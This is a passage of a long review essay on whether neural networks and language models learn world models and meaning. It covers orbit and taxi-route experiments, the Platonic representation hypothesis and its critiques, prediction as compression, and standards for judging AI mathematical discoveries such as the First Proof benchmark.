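The researchers also trained the network to predict gravitational force. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have inferred that mass from the positions. The researchers therefore included two force values from each test system in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They then used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. For one sample of solar systems, it returned a formula in which force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.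 It returned a different wrong formula for each of four other samples. When the same program was run on the predictions of a simple model that received the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

A search program can find a different odd formula in each sample because the predictions are inaccurate, so the strange formulas do not show that the network had learned five different laws of gravity. The inaccuracy still matters, because the network had predicted the orbits almost perfectly but could not use what it had learned to estimate force well.

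### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. A circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds in the network's internal coordinates, which makes it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

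Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates. They added noise to the earlier positions during training so the networks would learn to cope with small errors in their own predictions. These networks predicted orbits well, but their internal representations depended on how many earlier positions they could use.

Two positions are enough to apply Newton's method if the sun's mass is fixed. The next position approximately equals twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus the acceleration times the square of the time step. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet at a distance of 1 from the sun accelerates towards it at a rate of 1, and the time step is 0.2. Suppose the planet is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.980, −0.199). The formula gives 2(1, 0) − (0.980, −0.199) + 0.04(−1, 0) = (0.980, 0.199), which is the correct next point on a circular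 orbit to three decimal places.

A network that could use only two positions represented the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, but measures of the orbit's shape reached only about 0.9. With 100 positions, the network represented the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9, so its world model was closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. This helped with the prediction task it was trained on. It predicted more accurately than the two-position network because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise.

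Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian model would generalise to radically new situations, but they did not test this. They used only ordinary probes, so their results show that the networks contained information about forces but not whether the networks used it. Their sun always had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the sun's mass varied, so a network would have needed at least three positions to work out how strong gravity was. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, much as Huang and Li chose sine units for a task they knew to be periodic.

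### When a matching structure counts as a representation

According to the structural-correspondence account of representation, internal states represent something if the relations among them mirror the relations among the things represented and the system uses this match. A road map meets both conditions for a driver who plans a route with it. Beckmann and colleagues, citing work by the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Iwan Williams, argue that the random-walk taxi network does too. Its vectors mirror the intersections and streets, and the teleportation test shows that it uses them.

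The second condition excludes many accidental matches. For example, Beckmann and colleagues could read latitude and longitude from the network's intersection vectors with an R² of 0.988, although its training data contained no coordinates. But they did not show that the network uses this layout, so the layout does not yet qualify as a representation on this account.

The account does not fully answer Max Newman's objection, because another city with exactly the same street plan would match the network's vectors equally well.

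The taxi and Othello results also show that accurate prediction is poor evidence for or against a coherent world model. The shortest-route taxi network and Othello-GPT both predicted extremely well, but the taxi network did so without a good map, while Othello-GPT used an accurate internal board. The random-walk taxi network had a good map but made enough mistakes to seem to lack one. Training data can cause networks of the same general design to differ in this way, so a result from one domain does not establish what a model has learned in another.

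### Newer language models and video

The taxi and orbit networks learned from a single kind of data, whereas large language models were trained on text about maps, games and physics. Earlier language models still failed in similar ways. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved all of their simple seating puzzles when the clues determined the answer. But when two incomplete sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, scoring 0.21 out of 1.

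In a 2025 study of orbits, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the remaining values without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor, and none led to Newton's law.

*From Word to World* (2025) tested whether models could predict the results of actions in simulated environments described in text. In an environment with simple science tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 56.8% of the time, and 73.1% after seeing three examples. Smaller models trained on records of what happened in that environment reached 98%. On a simulated shopping site, where the possible results vary much more, accuracy levelled off at around 55% even with examples. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes another test in which leading models did little better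 than chance at reasoning several steps ahead about physical actions, which people found easy.

Developers have since released much stronger models, but comparable results for the best models of late 2026 do not seem to be available, so it is unclear how many of these failures remain in language models.

Video models still had trouble with basic physics in 2026. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts compared videos generated by five leading models with real footage of the same physical processes. They found at least one visible physical error in 83.3% of the generated videos shown from an observer's viewpoint and 93.5% of those shown from a first-person viewpoint. The standard is demanding because one mistake anywhere in a clip counts. If each clip had ten independent points where an error could occur, a model that avoided an error 84% of the time at each point would still produce errors in about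 83% of clips.

*PhyGround* (2026) points out that tired or biased raters can also distort human judgements of videos, and that a single overall score can hide which physical laws a model breaks. It therefore scores models separately on 13 laws.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026) measures quantities such as positions and angles in generated videos. Such a test could check, for example, whether a falling ball travels four times as far in twice the time, as it should if air resistance is negligible. Across 40 tasks and eight models, the paper found a gap between how smoothly the videos ran and how well they obeyed physical laws. Results also varied considerably between tasks and areas of physics.

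If a model generates a video in which a ball falls wrongly, the model may have no internal representation of how things fall, or it may have one and fail to use it in that scene, much as the taxi network had a good map but lost track of its position on it. Measuring the finished video cannot distinguish these explanations, but editing the model's internal activity as it generates the video might.

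## What a testable theory of learned meaning would have to predict

The experiments on Othello, taxi routes and orbits established, after training, what particular networks had learned. A theory of learned meaning would have to predict what a model will learn from a given corpus before anyone trains it. The second step of the meaning argument is that no such tested theory exists, so we need a standard for what would count as one.

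### Claims that could turn out false

The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. One falsifiable claim is that a transformer trained on random walks through a city will encode the street map and use it to recover from detours. It would be false if probes could not find the map, if editing the map did not change the routes, or if the network regularly failed to recover from detours. "Scale will bring understanding" is not falsifiable, because if a large model fails, a supporter can always say that it wasn't large enough.

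A theory that links a corpus to meaning should state three things in advance:

1. Which corpora and training objectives produce which internal structures, and which do not.
2. What a model with such a structure will do that a model without it will not.
3. Which observation would refute the theory, including how to make the measurement and what to compare it with.

The details in the last item matter because without them researchers can explain away a failed test. A theory that predicts only that Othello-GPT represents the board "somehow" could still be true after any number of failed probes, such as the linear probes that looked for black and white discs instead of "mine" and "yours".

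Some narrow results come close to this standard. Merrill and colleagues' theorem gives a condition under which a learner can always emulate a language's meaning. Liu and colleagues' orbit study suggests that the number of earlier positions a network can use affects whether it learns forces or ellipses. Neither result covers large models in general.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data such as text and images, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this hypothesis, images and text are like two sets of shadows, and large models increasingly recover what cast them. The paper gives three reasons to expect this: fewer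 representations work as the number of tasks grows, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which each event has exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either. Their learner gives each observation a vector, chosen so that multiplying any two vectors together, number by number, and adding up the results gives the pointwise mutual information of the two observations, apart from a constant. This quantity is log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))], where P(a) is how often a occurs and P(a, b) is how often a and b occur close together. Suppose a rainy street and an open umbrella each make up 10% of observations. If they were unrelated, they would make up 1% of nearby pairs. If they actually make up 5%, the quantity is log 5, or about 1.6. The captions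 occur exactly as often as the images, so the quantity is the same for them. A perfect model of the text and a perfect model of the images would therefore give the same measure of how closely any two events are related. Real photographs have many possible captions, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not strictly cover them.

To test real models, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model did the same with each caption. The two models use different coordinates, so their vectors can't be meaningfully compared directly. Instead, the researchers listed each item's k nearest neighbours in each model, counted how many were on both lists and divided by k. The similarity score is the average over all items.

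For example, suppose the items are a yellow taxi, a black van, a black cat and a white dog, and k is 1. If the taxi and the van are each other's nearest neighbours in both models, and so are the cat and the dog, the lists match for all four items and the score is 1. Random lists would score 1/3 on average, because each item has three possible neighbours. With n items, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1).

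Huh and colleagues set k to 10. Language models that were better at predicting text generally agreed more with vision models, even those trained only on images. But the scores reached only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

They also found that the similarities among 20 colour words in two language models roughly matched how people perceive colours, as did similarities calculated from which colours occur near each other in photographs. This supports Piantadosi and Hill's suggestion that text can record how colours are related.

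### How much the models really share

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways unrelated models can look alike. Global scores, which compare the similarities among all the items at once, tend to rise by chance when the vectors have more dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If both models have 30 layers, there are 900 pairs that could match by chance. Larger models tend to have more dimensions and more layers, so both effects could make similarity appear to increase with model size when it doesn't.

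To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures and captions no longer matched, then repeated the whole procedure to find a threshold that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed. If that threshold is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. The correction reduced the correlation between language ability and similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common global score called CKA, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

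Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. The toy example shows how this could happen if it is enlarged to eight items: a yellow and a black taxi, a yellow and a black van, a black and a white cat, and a black and a white dog. In this version, the vision model puts vehicles of the same colour closest together, and does the same with animals, while the language model puts taxi closest to taxi, van to van, cat to cat and dog to dog. The yellow taxi's nearest neighbour is then the yellow van in the vision model and the black taxi in the language model. With k = 1, the score drops from 1 to 0. With k = 3, it is 1 again, because both models list the other three vehicles for every vehicle and the other three animals for every animal.

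Something similar happened with real data. With k = 10, the score was 0.135 on 1,024 items but fell to 0.008 when the neighbours came from 15 million items. It remained stable when k was set to 1% of the number of items. The low score is still thousands of times higher than chance, so the models' representations do have something in common. But identical representations would agree at every scale, and pairs of models for the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the gap.

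Researchers still disagree about the overall geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each model. Stronger models shared more of these links, but this trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the shared links join nearest neighbours, so the comparison adds little to the nearest-neighbour score. They also found that correcting the best match over all layers can remove the global trend. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers, so they consider global convergence an open question.

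Some of the similarity may not come from what models learn. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained language models and 0.612 for trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared design.

The Platonic hypothesis is testable because it predicts that language models will become more similar to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models with the original 1,024 items. The newer models did not continue the earlier trend on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, but they partly continued it on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. This is evidence against the hypothesis but does not refute it, because the vision models stayed the same and may have limited the similarity.

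The hypothesis is much vaguer about what the models will converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what this "Platonic object" is. Huh and colleagues also did not say what score would count as convergence, so both sides can cite the score of 0.16 as support.

### Translating between models

If two models arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into the other's without knowing which vectors come from the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. Their system, vec2vec, learned from a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different sets of passages. Training pushed vec2vec to make translated vectors indistinguishable from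 the second model's real ones, to return a vector to its starting point when translating it there and back, and to keep similar vectors similar.

The researchers then translated vectors for new passages and checked whether each was closer to the correct vector than to any of the other 8,191 in its batch. For pairs of models built on different base networks, 82% to 100% of translated vectors passed this test, while untranslated vectors almost never did. The method did much worse on medical records, which were very unlike its training passages, with a success rate of 1% to 60% for these pairs.

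This is more informative than a similarity score, because the system has to find the right place for each passage. Like the bilingual dictionaries that Søgaard cites, it weakens the objection that the same relations fit many different worlds. But it supports only weak reference, because both models represent text.

Translating from a text-only model to an image-only model, without captioned pictures, would better test whether text can connect words with how things look. Koepke and colleagues point out that attempts to match images and text without paired examples have worked only in restricted settings, such as collections with 100 classes. Jha and colleagues tried vec2vec with CLIP, but CLIP had learned from captioned images, and they gave it only text. The success rate ranged from 0% to 72%.

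Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between models cannot establish what their internal states are about. They use a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs and also to a horse in poor light. The state may represent dogs, in which case its response to the horse is an error, or it may represent "dog or badly lit horse", in which case the response is correct. Two models with the same responses would be perfectly similar in either case. Landau and Keren recommend studying what a state does for the model in a particular task, as the interventions on Othello-GPT did.

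### Prediction as compression

Another argument for learned meaning starts from the training objective. A system that predicts text can also compress it, using about −log₂ p bits to store a token to which it gave probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The training loss therefore measures the length of the compressed corpus. The best way to compress a long record is often to work out what produced it. Ten years of hourly tide readings are about 87,600 numbers, but the positions of the moon and sun, with some constants for the harbour, predict most of the variation. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts human writing well enough must have modelled the people and events behind it.

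Grokking is a small example of this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes how a network's measured complexity tends to rise while it memorises examples and fall when it starts to generalise. This suggests that a simpler rule has replaced the memorised answers.

The argument has a gap, however, because models that work very differently inside can give the same probabilities and so have the same loss. The loss also ignores model size, so a model could achieve a low loss by memorising the corpus. Training puts little pressure on a model to learn facts that rarely matter. If a fact raises the probability of the correct token from one half to nearly one, but only once in every million tokens, learning it reduces the loss by only about one bit per million tokens. The network trained on shortest taxi routes predicted those routes very well without a good map.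 Huh and colleagues rely on a bias towards simplicity to fill this gap, but which models count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

Benjamin Spiegel makes a similar objection in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know fridges are bigger than apples. A model could instead learn a grammatical rule that allows apples in fridges but not fridges in apples. With a large enough corpus, it could learn such rules for other objects too. Spiegel conjectures that language models work like this, by memorising very abstract rules about symbols.

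An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. For 1,000 objects, separate rules would have to cover 999,000 ordered pairs, whereas a model that stored sizes would need only 1,000 numbers. The model with sizes should also be right about pairs that never occur together in its corpus. If researchers edited its stored size for the fridge, its answers comparing the fridge with other objects should change to match. A model with separate rules would have no such number to edit. A compression theory that predicted which corpora lead a model to store sizes would meet all three requirements, at least for this small piece of meaning.

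It is also unclear what counts as "what produced the text". Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of texts that their makers consider appropriate, rather than representing the world directly. Developers filter the corpus and later reward the kinds of answers they want, so the model's outputs partly reflect their choices. A supporter of the compression argument can accept this, since the facts still influence what people write and what developers select. But the argument then predicts that a model will learn about writers and developers, including their mistakes, and will learn about the facts only where those facts affect the text or the rewards.

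### Between behaviour and circuits

Some philosophers want a theory that is more detailed than a description of behaviour but more general than an account of individual circuits. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* uses David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Calling a language model a pattern matcher describes the problem but not the procedures. Kelly compares this to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but does not explain the river's course. Research on circuits can be too narrow. One team identified 26 attention heads that a small model uses to work out the indirect object of a sentence, but listing those heads does not explain the whole system.

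Kelly proposes that language models perform "representational compression", which preserves patterns that recur across human writing but loses the links between particular claims and their evidence. For example, a model can write a citation for a claim that it did not get from the cited source. Kelly adds that better prediction cannot by itself restore these links. This seems to be a point about what counts as evidence, so it is hard to see what experiment could refute it. An experiment could test the related claim that models remember widely repeated facts much better than they remember where those facts came from.

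*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding* makes more testable claims. It distinguishes three tiers of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding, in which a single internal feature connects different descriptions of the same thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding, in which the model connects features into facts and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding, in which one procedure replaces many memorised facts.

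For the first tier, the paper cites a feature in the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers strengthened the feature, the model mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions. The paper also predicts that a model will form features for a distinction, such as the one between the Golden Gate Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge, if and only if the distinction helps it predict the next token.

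This prediction is falsifiable, and it fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that their Othello network tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same moves. It is most useful in small worlds, where researchers can calculate which distinctions help. In a corpus of trillions of words, almost any distinction will help somewhere, so researchers would need to specify how much a distinction must help before a model learns it.

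### What follows from having no theory

None of these proposals is yet a general theory that meets all three requirements for large models. The models may still learn meaning, because something can happen before anyone can explain it. Aspirin, for example, relieved pain for decades before researchers worked out how.

A critic who says that models lack meaning also needs a testable theory. Bender and Koller's octopus argument provides one only if its defenders don't respond to every success by a model by saying that the task never required meaning.

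Philosophers have not agreed on a theory of how people acquire meaning either. Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning accidentally creates Swampman, an exact copy of a person. According to classical teleosemantics, Swampman's thoughts are not about anything, because they have no history of selection or learning. In Nicholas Shea's version, his thoughts can come to be about things as he learns from successes and failures. Since philosophers disagree even about an exact copy of a person, applying one of their theories to a language model would not settle whether the model learns meaning.

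The critic can answer that nearly everyone accepts that people grasp meaning, so a theory of human meaning only has to explain how they do it. A theory about models would also have to help establish that models grasp meaning at all. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence about models than about people, but it is not evidence that models fail to grasp meaning.

The critics are right that no tested general theory connects a training corpus to meaning. But researchers have tested whether training on particular corpora leads networks to form and use an internal representation of a board or a map, and have found cases where it does and cases where it doesn't, so it would be wrong to say that nothing testable connects the two. How much is still missing depends on which account of meaning is right. A tested theory of internal structure would supply most of what is missing if meaning is conceptual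 role, but not if meaning depends on function or on a word's history.

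## How to tell solving a new problem from repeating or recombining

A reader can verify a model's proof without a theory of meaning but may still doubt that the model solved the problem, because the proof could be a copy of one in the training corpus or a routine rearrangement of familiar steps. Whether a rearrangement counts as solving the problem depends on the standard, and people who argue about large models have at least four in mind.

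### Four standards for solving a problem

The weakest standard for solving a new problem is to answer it correctly without having seen the answer before. How the solver found the answer doesn't matter, so a pocket calculator meets this standard with nearly every multiplication.

In 2019, François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the new tasks. Suppose two systems with the same built-in knowledge both solve 80% of a new kind of puzzle, one after ten practice puzzles and the other after a million. The first is much more intelligent by this measure.

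Karl Popper held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then try to refute them. The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper's work, argues that a machine would need this ability to create explanations to be generally intelligent. He also argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from explaining what it is meant to explain. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter would work just as well with a different goddess and a different grievance. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to change, and it also implies that Australia has summer during Europe's winter. By this standard, a system could correctly predict the temperature every day without having explained the seasons.

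The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new things within existing rules, as when a chess player finds a new opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules. For example, mathematicians tried for centuries to derive Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his other postulates, then showed this was impossible by developing consistent geometries in which the postulate is false.

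A model that proves an open conjecture by combining two known methods meets the first standard. Whether it meets Chollet's standard depends on how much training and practice it needed. A follower of Deutsch would ask whether the model had guessed why the conjecture might be true and criticised those guesses, or had only searched until something passed a checker. In Boden's scheme, the proof is combinational or exploratory, so it fails only if genuine problem-solving must be transformational.

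### Abduction and Einstein's jump

Popper's method needs a supply of conjectures. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word "abduction" for inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, explains Peirce's three kinds of inference in terms of a rule, a case and a result. If the rule is that rain wets the street, the case is that it rained and the result is a wet street, they work as follows:

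- Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. It rained, so the street is wet.
- Induction goes from cases and results to the rule. The street was wet after every rainfall, so rain wets the street.
- Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case. The street is wet, so perhaps it rained.

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Abduction from a wet street can be wrong, because a street-cleaning lorry would also explain the water. Abduction can also produce a new rule, which is harder because there may be no list of candidates to choose from.

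Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that scientific invention requires. His case study is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it, Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and its one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to learn from, so induction could not have produced the new theory. Deduction could not have produced the theory's axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein reached them by imagining physical situations, and that a machine would need a physically consistent world model to do the same. He accepts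 that a current language model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if given Einstein's assumptions.

This argument shows that fitting astronomical data would not have been enough, but not that language models can only fit data. Zahavy himself says that an AI system searching the literature could plausibly have found the conflict between Newton's theory and the physics of light, which was a reason to look for new axioms even though the measurements gave none. His remaining claim is that a model could not propose the right axioms. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) replies that bodily experience may be only one of the ways to reach a hypothesis. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that Zahavy's limit is still in dispute after laboratory experiments confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses that the AI system Co-Scientist had generated. A confirmed hypothesis is a product of abduction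 in the ordinary sense, although it may not need new axioms.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tested one part of the jump, giving up a natural answer when the evidence excludes it. In its simplest problem, one input leads to one output through a hidden middle stage, and the solver has to say what the middle stage contains. The natural answer is a single element. The solver then learns that the middle stage has at most three elements and that some operation rearranges them. Doing the operation twice restores the original arrangement, and the element reached from the input stays where it is. A single element would leave nothing to rearrange, and if there were two, the one that isn't fixed would have nothing to swap with. The only solution is three elements, with one fixed and the other two swapping.

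Three of the fourteen models were especially reliable on a larger family of such problems. They gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra constraints, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all the models, the natural answer appeared once in 13,300 constrained answers. So models can readily abandon a default. But the researchers supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to find these himself.

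### Several ways to invent mathematics

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, accepts Zahavy's question but denies that the jump is a single ability. He describes four modes of invention in mathematics:

- Reflexive mathematics makes an existing practice into an object of study. In 1936 Alan Turing did this with the work of a clerk who calculates by following a rulebook.
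- Analogical mathematics borrows a structure from science. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy from physics to distinguish abstract systems that earlier measures could not tell apart.
- Problem-driven mathematics produces new concepts as a by-product of solving a problem. Évariste Galois worked out which equations have solutions that one can write using roots, and for this he associated each equation with a group of permutations of its solutions.
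- Bridging connects fields with no obvious relationship.

According to Gangloff, current systems do well when the type of object they are looking for is already fixed, as in a search for a counterexample, and badly when they have to invent the type. In work from 2021, for instance, a neural network found a strong correlation between two knot measurements that mathematicians already knew how to calculate, but a mathematician had to construct the theorem that explained the correlation. Gangloff thinks models mostly recombine moves they have learned, so more computing power would let them search the same space more thoroughly but would not add new types of object to it.

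He suggests that a new concept can be recognised afterwards because it is typically short and people reuse it to prove things they could not prove before, whereas a counterexample is typically long and specific to one problem. This is a useful sign but not a definition, because a counterexample can also be short and reusable. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that an AI found in July 2026 was short enough to check in seconds, and within days people had used it to build families of further counterexamples.

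Gangloff calls his position "a bet that could lose", which would happen if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved fruitful, or if scaled-up search alone produced a new basic concept. His evidence in August 2026 was that when systems chose for themselves what to search for, nearly all their headline results were examples or constructions. Two months later, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 of them (21%) as counterexamples, and most of the others prove or disprove general statements in other ways. These results make it harder to describe AI mathematics as mainly a search for examples, but they don't settle the bet, because people had posed the problems and a general proof can rely entirely on existing concepts.

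*Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) reports a small case that fits Gangloff's distinction better. Its author had found a lower bound that was essential for guessing the main theorem. When the author asked GPT-6 Astra for lower bounds in specific cases, it did not come up with this one, although it could prove the bound once given the statement. But the same model proved a key part of the theorem using a lemma it had stated itself, so it could invent an intermediate claim.

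### The same standards applied to people

Much human research also recombines known methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. One of his own tricks is to replace a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He found this trick in two of OpenAI's October solutions and still called them deeply creative. He considered the two problems as different as could be.

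Even famous proofs build on other people's concepts. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof* that Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only because William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a process that changes their shape. If only inventing the framework counted as solving a problem, we might have to say that Perelman did not solve the conjecture.

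A standard that few people meet can't separate people from machines, because nearly everyone fails it too. A critic can answer that models should be compared with the best that people have done. Some people have transformed their fields, and if no model could ever do so, that would be a real difference. But it would separate great inventors from both models and other people, and it would take time to establish. For example, Galois's main paper first appeared in a journal 14 years after his death. Gangloff's test of reuse works only in hindsight, so a concept that a model introduced in 2026 could hardly have passed it yet.

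The first standard is too lenient, since a calculator meets it. For most purposes, a reasonable middle course is to hold a model to the standard a supervisor sets for a doctoral student. The student must correctly answer a question whose answer they didn't already know, without copying, and must credit borrowed ideas. Applying even this standard to a model requires finding out what material it had already been given.

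### What nobody can check in a secret corpus

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results, which can be legitimate research. It can be hard to judge where a particular solution lies.

Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that claims about reasoning in language models are not falsifiable in Popper's sense. Companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for an earlier version of a supposed discovery. Developers also keep changing their models, so others can't repeat earlier experiments. Readers can't tell how much the human user contributed without seeing the full conversation, or how often the model succeeds without seeing the failed attempts.

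In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026, revised in June), Mossel presents the issue as a choice between models reasoning and models reproducing other people's work without credit. For any discovery attributed to an AI system, Mossel asks for the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the complete record of prompts and responses. IBM publishes the first three for its Granite models, but none of the major commercial developers releases its data. Even a searchable corpus might not settle whether a model reproduced earlier work, because the same idea could appear there in another language or formulation.

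Mossel is right that secrecy about training data makes it hard to confirm that a proof is new. Still, anyone who finds an earlier publication can refute a claim of novelty without access to that data. A sceptic's claim that the model must have found the proof in its training data is much harder to refute, because only the developer could search the data. That claim is also fairly implausible for a well-known problem, since specialists who had worked on the problem for decades would probably have known of a published solution, though it is more plausible for an obscure lemma.

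### Solved but unpublished problems

Abouzaid and colleagues designed First Proof to work without knowing what is in a model's training corpus, which is secret. They collected ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had answered the questions but had not put the answers online or presented them in talks, so the models could search the internet freely. By October 2026 there had been three rounds, each with ten new problems.

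| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | The participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Who judged the answers | Mathematicians, informally | About 30 expert referees | 30 expert referees |
| Best system | Google's Aletheia, about 6 | ProofCouncil, 6 or 7 | ProofCouncil, 9 |
| Solved by at least one system | About 8 | 7 | 10 |

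The February results are the least certain. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that specialists disagreed about one of Aletheia's six proofs, and that the best publicly available models had solved only two of the problems in the organisers' own trials. OpenAI's entry seemed to get five right, but the company explained in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts.

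*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure. The organisers ran every system themselves for up to 24 hours, without human help, and at least two referees judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best entrant was ProofCouncil, a harness, meaning software that calls several models many times and has them check one another's work. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports a score of six, while the organisers' later figures imply seven.

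One June problem shows how close an unpublished question can be to published work. The mathematician Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, which had been an open question for almost 50 years. For the test, he asked for a proof that √3 is also the limit for bands made from triangles that are stretched and squeezed in a certain way, which his theorem does not directly cover. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could adapt it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. Two of those three reused the labels from his paper without citing it.

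These answers meet the first standard, but a human author who submitted them would have been accused of plagiarism. Other answers were more original. In one problem, several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each lands heads with probability p. The task was to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. The human authors' main idea was to connect this with a conjecture about sums of numbers, which let them prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed the connection but proved the inequality for p = 2/k, where k is any whole number from 6 up, and the referees judged that part to be new. On a problem about random processes, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. The human solutions also varied in originality. On a logic problem, the human authors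 described their own solution as a "remix" of a familiar structure.

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that the unsolved problems were further from the published literature in their direction and methods, but not necessarily harder (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s report). This supports the version of the interpolation argument in which models are reliable on problems whose methods are close to those in their data. However, Williams made this judgement after seeing which problems the systems had failed on, so it is a hypothesis for later rounds to test.

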